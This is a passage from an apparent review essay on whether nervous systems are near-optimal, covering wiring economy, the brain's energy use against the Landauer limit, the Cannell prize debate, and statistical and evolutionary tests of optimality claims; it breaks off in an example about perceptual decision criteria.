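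It is less certain that surface area determines the resources a neuron needs. Physics Today's *The new math of network optimization, courtesy of string theory* (2026) explains that the outer surface is often the part of a nerve cell that takes the most resources to build. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of those resources must also include the neuron's volume, which their method cannot minimise. Their simulations suggest that a junction with a small surface usually has a small volume too.

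The theory is also local, in that it predicts the shape of a junction from the links around it but not the size of the whole network. Across the six kinds of network, the total length averaged 25 per cent more than the Steiner tree's. In neurons, some of the extra length may shorten delays, which would fit the trade-off between material and delay that Pallasdies and colleagues describe, but Meng and colleagues did not test this.

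The new results are a serious correction to the older claims about branches. Neurons do not minimise length, either at their junctions or in total, and treating them as wires or simple cylinders misses features that are common in real cells. The placement studies are less affected, because they approximate connections as straight lines between areas or cell bodies, and the details of a junction make little difference to the total amount of wiring in a long, thin fibre. A theory of surfaces therefore does not undermine the 32 per cent saving found in the macaque or the finding that the worm's ganglia are well placed.

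### Maps in the cortex

Wiring economy may also explain why the cortex contains maps. In primate V1, neighbouring neurons usually respond most strongly to edges at similar angles. The preferred angle changes steadily around certain points, forming a pattern called a pinwheel. Further along the visual pathway, neurons that respond to faces form clusters, as do neurons that respond to places.

Such an arrangement can save wire. Suppose eight neurons sit in a row, one unit apart. Four respond best to vertical edges and four to horizontal ones, and each neuron connects to the other three of its kind. The connections need 40 units of wire if the two kinds alternate along the row, but only 20 if each kind has its own half.

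A map saves wire only if neurons connect mostly to others that respond to similar things. If each neuron instead connected to the four with the opposite preference, separating the two kinds would need 64 units of wire and alternating them only 44. The best evidence that maps save wire comes from cases where the connections are known. Kaiser and Hilgetag, who found so much waste in the layout of whole areas, cite earlier work that found optimal placement in ocular dominance columns, the strips of V1 that respond mainly to one eye. They suggest that placement is more likely to be optimal where two regions connect directly, because there are no intermediate steps for shortcuts to bypass.

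*Neuroscientists use AI to simulate how the brain makes sense* (Ramachandran, 2024) describes a neural network from Stanford that shows how maps could arise during learning. Eshed Margalit and colleagues arranged the network's artificial neurons on a flat sheet, like the cortex. They trained it on images without labels and required nearby neurons to respond similarly. The network developed pinwheels in the part that corresponds to V1, and clusters for faces and places in a later part. The type of training mattered more than the team had expected, and learning without labels made the model a better match for the brain.

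The Stanford group thinks that maps like these keep the brain's wiring simple. But the training rule rewarded similarity between neighbours and did not penalize wire length, so some kind of smooth map was bound to appear. More interestingly, the same rule produced both the pinwheels and the clusters. The experiment shows that a preference for similar neighbours, combined with natural images, is enough to create realistic maps. To show that real maps are near-optimal in wire length, someone would have to measure the connections between their neurons and calculate how much wire other arrangements would need.

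## How far is the brain from physical limits on the energy of computing?

The whole human brain uses about 20 watts, and nerve fibre accounts for only part of that. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, report that the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but takes 20 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. The brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy during demanding tasks than at rest.

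Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps in a computation, so we can ask how much less than 20 watts a brain could use. Published answers range from hardly any less to tens of millions of times less. They differ mainly because of different assumptions about what a synapse computes and which kinds of computer are allowed.

### How the brain spends its energy

Most of the energy for signalling is used to pump ions. Spikes and synaptic signals let sodium into a cell, and pumps push it out again, using one molecule of ATP (the cell's energy carrier) for every three ions. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used this to work out an energy budget for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) revised that budget.

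| Share of signalling energy in the cortex | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving signals at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Keeping the membrane at its resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling chemical messengers | 6% | 9% |

The share for spikes fell because the first budget relied on measurements from the squid's giant axon, which lets in four times as much sodium as a spike needs. Later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 24 per cent more than the minimum. Their use of sodium is therefore near-optimal, given the area of membrane they have to charge and the height of the spike.

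The table leaves out upkeep, such as replacing proteins. Howarth and colleagues estimate that upkeep takes a quarter of the energy used in rodent cortex, but estimates for the whole brain reach half. The other shares are uncertain too. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that researchers may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold chemical messengers.

### Why neurons fire slowly and synapses often fail

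According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, a neuron could fire about 500 times a second and would convey the most information at about 250. The average rate is about 4 times a second.

A simple model shows why. It divides time into windows of 2 milliseconds, each with or without a spike, and ignores noise. Information is greatest when half the windows contain a spike, but as spikes become rarer, it falls much more slowly than the number of spikes. The last column of the table uses the 2012 budget with upkeep included. At 4 spikes a second, the neuron uses about 60 per cent of its energy on spikes and synapses, and would use the other 40 per cent even if it were silent.

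| Spikes per second | Bits per second | Bits per spike | Bits per unit of energy, compared with the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 | 8.4 | 90% |
| 10 | 71 | 7.1 | 100% |
| 250 | 500 | 2.0 | 35% |

In this model, the best firing rate for a neuron is about 10 spikes a second. Lower rates would be better if only spikes used energy, but a neuron also uses a fixed amount whether or not it fires, which makes very low rates wasteful. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, puts the best rate below 10. The same reasoning favours sparse codes, in which few neurons are active at once. Attwell and Laughlin predict from their energy budget that no more than 15 per cent should be.

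Synapses release their chemical messenger after only about 20 per cent of spikes, but this unreliability wastes less than it seems to. A neuron with 8,000 synapses, whose inputs each fire 4 times a second, receives 32,000 spikes a second and sends 4, so it can't pass on most of the information it receives. Each failure also saves the energy needed to pump ions out of the receiving cell, which is the largest item in the energy budget. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tested this idea in a model network that learned to recognise objects in images. Unreliable release increased the information the network conveyed about the object for a given strength of synaptic current.

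All this is evidence that neurons use energy sparingly, but each bit still takes a lot of energy by the standards of physics. Karbowski (2024), in *Information thermodynamics*, gives the energy needed to send one bit through a synapse as about 10⁵ kT, and the energy for a synapse to learn one bit as 5 × 10⁶ kT. Here kT is the scale of energy in random thermal motion.

### The Landauer limit

Imagine a box that contains a single gas molecule and stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. To erase the bit, we have to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. We can do this by slowly pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half is open. The molecule's average pressure in a volume v is kT/v, so for a box of volume V the piston does this much work:

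W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The temperature stays the same, so all of this energy leaves the box as heat.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Erasure reduces the memory's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding k ln 2 of entropy to surroundings at temperature T therefore takes kT ln 2 of heat. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston 2012) reports that physicists first measured this heat by moving a tiny bead between two laser traps.

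At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The limit applies only to steps that lose information. A computer that always kept enough information to run its steps backwards could in principle use less energy. Riedel says converting a program to reversible form makes it two or three times slower at worst. But the conversion saves almost no energy on present machines, which waste thousands of times kT on each operation for other reasons.

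### Ten million times the limit, or ten?

The synapses of a human brain handle roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by these rates gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event, which is 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. A spike uses even more energy. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts it at 23 × 10⁻¹² joules, enough to erase about 8 billion bits at the limit.

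But a synaptic event may achieve more than erasing one bit would. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that the brain performs 6 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second and that each erases 128 bits, which would take at least 2.4 watts. The paper attributes only about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, and concludes that this is 1.26 times the minimum. With 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, though, each event would have to do the work of about 6,000 such operations.

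In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell makes the more modest assumption that each synaptic event is roughly one multiplication, of an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The synapse does this in analogue form, with the number of ions that cross the membrane representing the result. That number varies randomly, with a scatter of about √N around an average of N. To keep the scatter below one part in 256 of the average, which is 8-bit precision, N has to be at least 256², or about 65,000.

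Cannell rounds this to 100,000 and notes that it matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane in a typical synaptic event. At about 0.1 electronvolts per ion, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 50 times the Landauer limit.) Cannell estimates that sending signals along the brain's fibres takes at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. By these estimates, the brain's actual power is only about ten times the minimum.

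Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had put the gap at about a millionfold. In the discussion beneath *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he objects that a synapse releases thousands of messenger molecules and lets in thousands of ions, then has to pump them all back, and he questions why a nearly perfect machine would need so many. Cannell replies that a synapse also stores the strength of its connection and adjusts it during learning. A digital circuit doing the same work would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each of which uses energy.

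*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, points out that nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analogue. An ideal digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing 16 bits, which would use about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000 for the analogue version. Cannell answers that nobody knows how to build the ideal device, and that real digital multipliers contain many parts joined by wires.

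The precision matters as much as the method. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at about 5 bits. By the same √N rule, 5 bits of precision requires only about 1,000 ions. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the more precise ones use most of the energy.

| What one synaptic event is assumed to require | Minimum energy in joules | Energy the brain uses, as a multiple of the minimum |
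|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 7 million to 70 million |
| Ideal digital multiplication of 8-bit numbers | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 400,000 to 4 million |
| Analogue multiplication at 5 bits (1,000 ions) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1,250 to 12,500 |
| Analogue multiplication at 8 bits (100,000 ions) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 12 to 125 |

The last row assumes 8-bit precision for every synaptic event, but a synapse that ignores four spikes out of five isn't that precise. If these failures were the only source of noise, measuring the synapse's strength to one part in 256 would require averaging its responses to about 260,000 spikes, which would take 18 hours at 4 spikes a second. A neuron can average over many synapses instead, but then the precision belongs to the whole group, so counting 8 bits for every event overstates the minimum energy.

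Another critic in the prize discussion doubts that synaptic events are the right thing to count. Simulating the gas in a box might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the gas isn't doing that much useful computing. Similarly, modelling a synaptic event may take one multiplication even if the brain could think just as well with far fewer events. Engineers can often remove many connections from an artificial network without changing its behaviour much. Cannell replies that the same is true of any program on a graphics chip, and people still rate the chip by the operations it can perform. That is a fair way to rate hardware, but it means the factor of ten describes only how efficiently the brain performs synaptic events, not how many of them thinking requires.

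### Does a reliable bit have to cost more?

Cannell also argues that the Landauer limit is too low to be useful. If only kT ln 2 of energy separates the two states of a bit, heat will flip it constantly. A fast, reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times as much.

DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but denies that erasing it has to waste all that energy. In principle, a machine can recover most of it. In the example of the molecule in the box, a piston that moves slowly enough does only kT ln 2 of work and still leaves the molecule in the left half with certainty. In a comment on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Cannell objects that low average energy use over many attempts is not the same as erasing one particular bit reliably. That doesn't answer the piston example, where every attempt succeeds.

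Cannell's better answer is that conventional computers, including present-day chips and brains, don't recover the energy, and that the argument was always about machines of this kind. Reversible computers might eventually beat the brain, but Cannell expects them to be large, slow and very sensitive to disturbance. When a commenter complained that the phrase "thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggests a much stronger claim, Cannell agreed to specify "conventional computation" in future.

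The disagreement about reliability is partly about physics, where DaemonicSigil is right, and partly about which computers to compare with the brain. Cannell's choice of computers is reasonable for forecasting the next few years of hardware, but it can't support a claim about what the laws of physics allow. Riedel, who was discussing those laws, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

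### Do wires have to lose energy?

The dispute about wires is more clearly about physics. Cannell treats a wire as a row of elements about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit to the next and loses up to an electronvolt. Sending a bit 1 millimetre would then use about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules), or perhaps 10 with elaborate error correction. Wires on real chips lose about this much, which Cannell took as support for the model.

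Thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move information. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why the model also fails for ordinary metal wires. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously, so there is no row of separate bits to copy.

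Byrnes attributes the loss to charging the wire to change its voltage, which uses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a signal above the noise in the wire. Running the wire at the lower voltage would therefore cut the loss about 500,000-fold. Engineers would need tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch to do this. Byrnes thinks several approaches are sound in principle but doesn't expect any to reach commercial chips soon.

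At 500 millivolts, this explanation predicts a loss of around 10 femtojoules per millimetre, so it fits real chips about as well as Cannell's model does. The two models' predictions differ for other wires, where the evidence supports Byrnes's. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable. With a 1-watt input signal, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. It therefore loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of the lower of Cannell's two figures.

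A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the model to papers by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and others about chips packed as densely as possible. In those papers, the energy assigned to each element of wire is a simplified way to count the energy needed to copy one switch's output to several others nearby. For long wires, the same researchers used the formula that Byrnes uses.

Cannell replied that "fundamental" was the wrong word, and that his claim was about a trade-off between size, speed and energy. A coaxial cable saves energy because it is far thicker than an axon or a wire on a chip. Cannell also estimates that the thinnest axons lose about as much energy per bit as his model predicts, and that axons with an insulating sheath lose about as much as the copper wires on chips. If evolution and engineering reached similar values with different materials, both may be near the same Pareto frontier.

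This is weak evidence for a frontier, because the loss in chips depends on the voltage that today's transistors need. A longer axon does use more energy, but that is because ion channels have to renew a spike as it travels, and metal wires have no such channels.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize, gave it to four of Cannell's critics, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil. The prize rewarded new technical arguments rather than correctness, but the debate did change the organiser's mind. Gietelink Oldenziel once gave a talk supporting Cannell's view and now considers the wire model "likely invalid", but still finds much of value in Cannell's account of design trade-offs.

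### Could a brain be smaller or faster?

Cannell estimates that the brain is at most 100 times wider than its synapses and wiring strictly require, and more likely 10 times. Heat is the obstacle to shrinking it. If the brain could lose heat only by radiating it from 0.01 square metres of surface, 10 watts would boil the blood, and a smaller brain would get even hotter.

However, a sphere with the brain's volume has about five times that surface, which would bring the calculated temperature below freezing. A critic in the discussion of DaemonicSigil's post also points out that radiation is the wrong mechanism, because blood cools the brain and is at most about 2.5 °C cooler than the tissue. By the critic's calculation, a brain half as wide would have wires half as long and so use half the power. It would have a quarter of the surface, but the heat would travel only half as far, so the temperature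 would stay the same. Cannell doubts this, because less coolant can flow through a smaller surface and a given amount of coolant can absorb only so much heat. Neither argument establishes how small a brain could be, and a machine could use a much colder liquid than blood.

The brain is also slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and axons carry signals at up to 100 metres a second. Computer chips run at about a billion cycles a second, and their signals travel at around half the speed of light, so both figures are about a million times higher. Cannell attributes the difference to energy use. A machine that did the brain's work in the same way but a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts, and one a million times faster would need 10 megawatts.

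With only 10 watts, a designer can build a large, slow memory or a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is more useful to a long-lived animal, which has a lifetime of experience to store. The brain's slowness may therefore be near-optimal given an animal's energy supply, but a computer can draw far more power.

### Brains and chips

A single transistor is closer to the Landauer limit than a synapse is. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites a 2017 figure of about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for one switch, a few thousand times the limit. But a multiplication takes many switches, and fetching the numbers to be multiplied also uses energy.

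Fetching those numbers usually takes more energy than computing with them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes estimates of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 million femtojoules for fetching them from memory. A synaptic event uses 20 to 200 femtojoules by the calculation above, so the addition uses no more energy than a synaptic event, while the fetch uses 6,500 to 65,000 times as much. A synapse avoids the fetch because it stores the strength of its connection where it uses it.

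Chips reduce the energy spent fetching data by using each number many times. Cannell says that graphics chips can do about 1,000 low-precision operations for every access to memory. If a chip fetches one 8-bit number instead of two 32-bit ones, and uses it 1,000 times, each use takes about 160 femtojoules, which is within the range for a synaptic event. This works when the chip runs the same network on many inputs at once, but with a single input it uses nearly every number it fetches only once. In 2022, Cannell estimated that a graphics chip needed about 30 times as much power as the brain for a similar rate of operations, without counting most of the energy used to move data.

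Comparisons between whole machines are harder to interpret. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, report that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer. They also cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That calculation used the energy costs of a project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, so it is weak evidence of how much energy a machine would need to do the same tasks without simulating a brain. Chiel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can state the brain's efficiency in operations per watt until researchers agree on a biological equivalent of a computer's operation.

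The explanation of how the brain saves energy is better supported. On today's AI chips, which multiply large, dense tables of numbers, energy use grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons. In the brain it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, because each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others and few are active at once. Some experimental chips already borrow this approach, such as Intel's Loihi 2, which computes and communicates with spikes to reduce its power consumption.

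## Can a claim that a neural system is optimal be tested?

A synapse that transmits only one spike in five looks better designed once we count the energy it saves. The redundant responses of parasol cells would also look better if someone found a task that needed them. In both cases, changing the objective or the constraints would make an apparent flaw look like good design. If theorists could always make such a change, we would learn nothing about a nervous system by calling it near-optimal.

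### A story for every trait

The best-known version of this objection is in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), which begins with the central dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. The dome rests on round arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome on round arches has such spaces. Artists filled the four at St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect planned the building around them.

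Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists often make the visitor's mistake. These biologists divide an animal into traits, explain each trait as the best solution to some problem, and blame any flaw on a trade-off with another trait. If one explanation fails, they look for another of the same kind.

One of the paper's examples concerns mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less often, their own mates. They were less aggressive in the later tests. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. But by the second test each male had already seen the dummy and may have learned to ignore it. Showing it to some males for the first time after the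 eggs were laid would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Another team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that males were never aggressive toward their mates after inspecting the dummy. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, and concluded that both sets of results fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin question the use of a theory that can't fail.

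Theories of the retina allow similar freedom. After a change in contrast, some ganglion cells become less sensitive and others become more sensitive. Młynarski describes a model with two objectives that often conflict: encoding each stimulus accurately and quickly detecting that the environment has changed. The model reproduces both kinds of cell by weighting these objectives differently. It may be right, but a theory that can give every cell type its own objective could fit almost any retina.

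### Predictions that could fail

Defenders of optimality models reply that a good model makes predictions before anyone takes the measurements. For example, Laughlin calculated the fly's response curve from scenery alone. Młynarski points out that theorists had linked the shape of surrounds to noise long before Gupta and colleagues measured how surrounds vary across the mouse retina.

A prediction is risky if it would probably fail were the theory false. We can express the support that a successful prediction gives as a ratio:

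support = probability of the result if the theory is true / probability of the result if it is false

A theory that predicts only whether something will rise or fall has an even chance of being right by luck, so a correct prediction at most doubles the odds in its favour. When rival theories predict the same result, observing it gives hardly any reason to prefer one over another, which is why Gabor-like receptive fields are such weak evidence about the purpose of V1.

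Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review a case in which further data helped distinguish between the rivals. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex. Each one fires when a rodent stands at any point of a hexagonal lattice that extends across the floor. The cells belong to a handful of groups called modules. Lattices in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but different positions.

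Several theories explain grid cells as an efficient code for position, and some of them produce hexagonal lattices. But one influential family of models produces lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, a pattern experimenters do not find in animals. These models also require input from cells whose activity fits real recordings poorly. Other natural versions of efficient coding produce no lattices, because in the best code each cell fires in a single place.

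Theories do better if they also require the brain to keep track of position as the animal moves. The lattices in a module are shifted copies of each other, so when the animal steps north, the currently active cell determines which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. When theorists combine this requirement with limits on activity and a suitable measure of how well the code conveys position, several modules appear. The theories still don't fully explain cells that fire in a lattice but also respond to the direction the animal faces.

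Other evidence for this objective doesn't depend on the shape of the lattices. When experimenters removed one type of receptor from the region, they disrupted grid cells but left other cells that respond to position intact, and the animals became worse at tracking their own movement. Independent evidence like this is a good answer to Gould and Lewontin because it limits which objectives a theorist can choose.

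Different objectives can also predict different responses. Młynarski and Hermundstad (2018), in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, give the example of an animal watching for a predator. At first it needs enough detail to tell fur from grass, but once it has spotted the predator, the details of the fur no longer matter. They modelled an environment with two states and a 1 per cent chance of switching between them at each step. A code designed to identify the current state became more detailed after a switch and less detailed once the state was clear. A code designed to reconstruct every stimulus used more resources and led to different kinds of error.

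The first code shares some features with real neurons, such as firing rates that adapt, but physiologists already knew about them. A riskier prediction is that such codes should respond symmetrically to rises and falls in the stimulus's average but asymmetrically to rises and falls in its variability.

Motion vision provides another demanding test. Natural scenes contain a few very bright points and many slightly dark ones, so comparing three points in space and time can reveal motion that comparing pairs would miss. The best possible motion detector should therefore use triplets. According to Clark and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, humans, monkeys, fish and flies perceive or respond to motion in such three-point patterns. The simple model in which insects multiply signals from pairs of points can't explain this.

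Clark and Fitzgerald warn that a system can be optimal at one level of description but not at another. A fly might use the best method of estimating motion and still waste energy in the cells that carry it out. They use the best possible detector as a point of comparison, without trying to settle whether motion detectors are optimal. The 2008 paper *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* takes a similar view of biology in general, arguing that optimality models will stay useful whether or not natural selection is as powerful as adaptationists think.

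### When 95 per cent is a poor score

Even a well-chosen objective can give a misleading score. For example, a noiseless neuron might fire one spike if brightness exceeds its threshold and otherwise stay silent. It conveys the most information, 1 bit, when half of all brightnesses exceed the threshold. If only 37 per cent do, it still conveys 0.951 bits, or 95 per cent of the maximum.

Now suppose biology restricts the threshold so that between 30 and 70 per cent of brightnesses exceed it. If we choose a threshold at random from this range, the neuron conveys 0.961 bits on average. About two-thirds of random designs do at least as well as the real neuron, so its 95 per cent is slightly worse than we would expect by chance.

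Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, therefore use a normalised score:

normalised score = (real score − average random score) / (best score − average random score)

The best design scores 1 and an average random design scores 0. The table shows the result for the example neuron, and what happens if biology allows every possible threshold.

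| Share of brightnesses that may exceed the threshold | Average random design | Random designs at least as good as the neuron | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70% | 0.961 bits | 65% | −0.26 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.721 bits | 26% | 0.82 |

The neuron conveys the same information in both rows. Its normalised score changes because the set of possible designs has changed, so anyone who uses this method has to justify their choice of set. Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects their results.

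### Optimality as a prior

Real recordings are limited and noisy, so researchers rarely know a neuron's exact design. Młynarski and colleagues deal with this by turning the claim of optimality into a prior, which is a statement of how probable each design is before anyone looks at the data:

P(θ) ∝ exp[βU(θ)]

Here θ is a design, U is its score on the proposed objective, and β sets how strongly the prior favours high scores. If β is 0, all designs are equally likely. If β is 10, a design that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. As β grows without limit, the prior concentrates on the highest-scoring design, which is the traditional claim that the system is optimal.

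To test for optimality, the researchers calculate how probable the recordings are under each value of β and compare the best-fitting value with β = 0. They then simulate randomly designed systems to see how often chance would produce as large an advantage over β = 0. A system can pass this test without being at the optimum. Młynarski and colleagues think requiring the exact optimum would be too strict, because evolution may not have reached it yet or the theorist may have the constraints slightly wrong.

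With enough data, even a tiny preference for high scores would be statistically significant, so the strength of the preference matters more than its significance. Młynarski and colleagues measured that strength in three nervous systems.

| Neurons | Proposed objective | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 in macaque V1 | Sparse responses to natural images | 0.69 |
| 117 ganglion cells in rats | Removing what past brightness predicts | 0.85 |
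| The same 117 ganglion cells | Conveying brightness at each instant | Below 0 |
| 126 in the worm *C. elegans* | Cheap connections to muscles | Above 0.9 |

Młynarski and colleagues compared each of 250 receptive fields in V1 with a million random filters. They found that 204 of the fields gave sparser responses than 95 per cent of the random filters, whereas chance would produce only about 12. Scores varied widely, however, and the neurons fell into three groups: 135 with a score of 0.94, 95 with a score of 0.52 and 20 with a score near 0. The lower scores may reflect other constraints or objectives, or a population that works well as a whole even though some of its neurons are not especially sparse. The researchers present the analysis as a demonstration of the method rather than a conclusion about whether V1 is optimal.

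The result also depends on what the system is compared with. V1-like filters produce much sparser responses than random filters, but Eichhorn and colleagues found that these filters remove only slightly more redundancy than random decorrelating filters.

The rat results show that this method can reject an objective. The ganglion cells are much better than chance at removing the predictable part of a signal but worse than chance at tracking its current value. However, the score of 0.85 was calculated with each cell's timescale held fixed, because impossibly fast responses would otherwise score best on the objective. The cells scored 0.74 when compared with the best filter of any shape and timescale.

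For the worm, the group also had to work out how the cost of a connection grows with its length. Suppose a neuron makes two synapses with a muscle at the head and one with a muscle at the tail. To minimize the total cost, it should sit at the head if cost is proportional to distance, but a third of the way to the tail if cost is proportional to distance squared. Młynarski and colleagues estimated the power of distance from the neurons' positions instead of choosing it in advance. They got 1.6 for connections to muscles and 1.9 for connections to sense organs, and confirmed an earlier estimate of about 0.5 for connections between neurons.

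Estimating the power this way accounts for the uncertainty, so it is better than adjusting the power by hand until the predictions look right. But a theory with a different power for each kind of connection is also easier to fit. Młynarski and colleagues warn that the more flexible the objective, the easier it is to call a system optimal. If the objective could take any form, their method would find one that the animal maximises. They therefore consider only theories that predict more features of the system than they have adjustable settings.

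### What can evolution optimise?

Optimality models of behaviour often assume that if a trait is important enough, natural selection will overcome any genetic or developmental obstacles to improving it. Orzack and Sober (1994) state this assumption explicitly in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*. Gould and Lewontin accept that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution but give several reasons to doubt the assumption.

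Chance can keep natural selection from reaching an optimum. A new mutation that increases an animal's reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through the population. If the advantage is 1 per cent, about 98 out of 100 such mutations disappear. When the advantage is no larger than one divided by the population size (0.01 per cent for a population of 10,000), the worse version of a gene often replaces the better one.

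Garrigan and colleagues argue that small advantages in the mixture of cones add up over many generations. But they add up only if they are large enough to outweigh chance, and nobody knows how many extra offspring an animal gains from a slightly better mixture.

Traits are also linked. When experimenters bred mice for body size alone, brain size changed as well, roughly in proportion to body weight to the power of 0.35. Breeding mice to twice their original weight would enlarge their brains by about 27 per cent without any selection for a larger brain.

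Selection can even spread a trait that does not improve an animal's design. Gould and Lewontin imagine a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays, although there is only enough food for the original number of young. The mutation spreads because its carriers produce a larger share of the eggs, but no more young survive than before.

An organism's traits also depend on its evolutionary history. Land snails on windy coasts in the Bahamas usually have thick, white, squat shells. The shells can become white in two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all 12 combinations occur. The combination a population has probably depends on which changes happened first, not on which combination is best.

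We should expect natural selection to bring traits closest to optimal when they strongly affect reproduction and can improve in small steps without disrupting much else. A neuron's sensitivity or the size of its receptive field may be such a trait. An organ's basic layout is less likely to be one, because it forms early in development, when a small error can have large effects later.

### The backward-facing retina

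The vertebrate retina has a layout that few engineers would choose. Its photoreceptors are at the back, so light passes through the other layers of cells first. The ganglion cells' fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap with no photoreceptors, which gives each eye a blind spot. The octopus has a similar eye, but its photoreceptors are at the front and its nerve fibres are behind them, so it has no blind spot.

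Defenders of the vertebrate retina point to Müller cells, glial cells that support neurons and stretch through most of the retina's thickness. Franze and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, found that these cells in guinea pigs guide light to the photoreceptors with little scattering. The retina's layout also places the photoreceptors against tissue that helps renew their pigment, close to a rich blood supply.

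This defence makes the retina look much less wasteful, but it doesn't show that facing backwards is best. The Müller cells may just make good use of a layout that exists for other reasons. At the centre of gaze, where human vision is sharpest, the inner layers of the retina are pushed aside, which suggests that they interfere with the image elsewhere. To show that the layout is near-optimal, someone would have to compare it with a forward-facing retina that had an equally good supply of blood and pigment. Even if the forward-facing retina were better, vertebrates might be unable to evolve it without many generations of worse eyes.

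Nerve fibres are slow for a similar reason. Evolution has sped them up in two main ways, by making them thicker and by wrapping them in an insulating sheath. Squid lack the sheath and rely on thickness. Their giant axons can be half a millimetre wide, yet conduct only about as fast as a sheathed mammalian fibre 4 micrometres wide, which has less than a ten-thousandth of the cross-section. Squid and mammals are both limited to fibres made of living membrane. Among such fibres, a sheathed axon may be near-optimal in speed for its thickness, but it is still far slower than a metal wire.

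### Why people make suboptimal decisions

In perception experiments, researchers can set the objective and control the input, which makes suboptimal performance harder to explain away. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews the many experiments in which people fall short of the best possible decisions, and describes eight classes of failure. For example, people trade speed against accuracy badly, misjudge how confident they should be, and give the wrong weight to different cues.

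People also often misplace their criterion, the strength of evidence at which they report seeing something. They should lower it when a target appears on most trials, but they tend to lower it too little. Suppose a target appears on 80 per cent of trials and the observer's sensitivity, d′, is 1.

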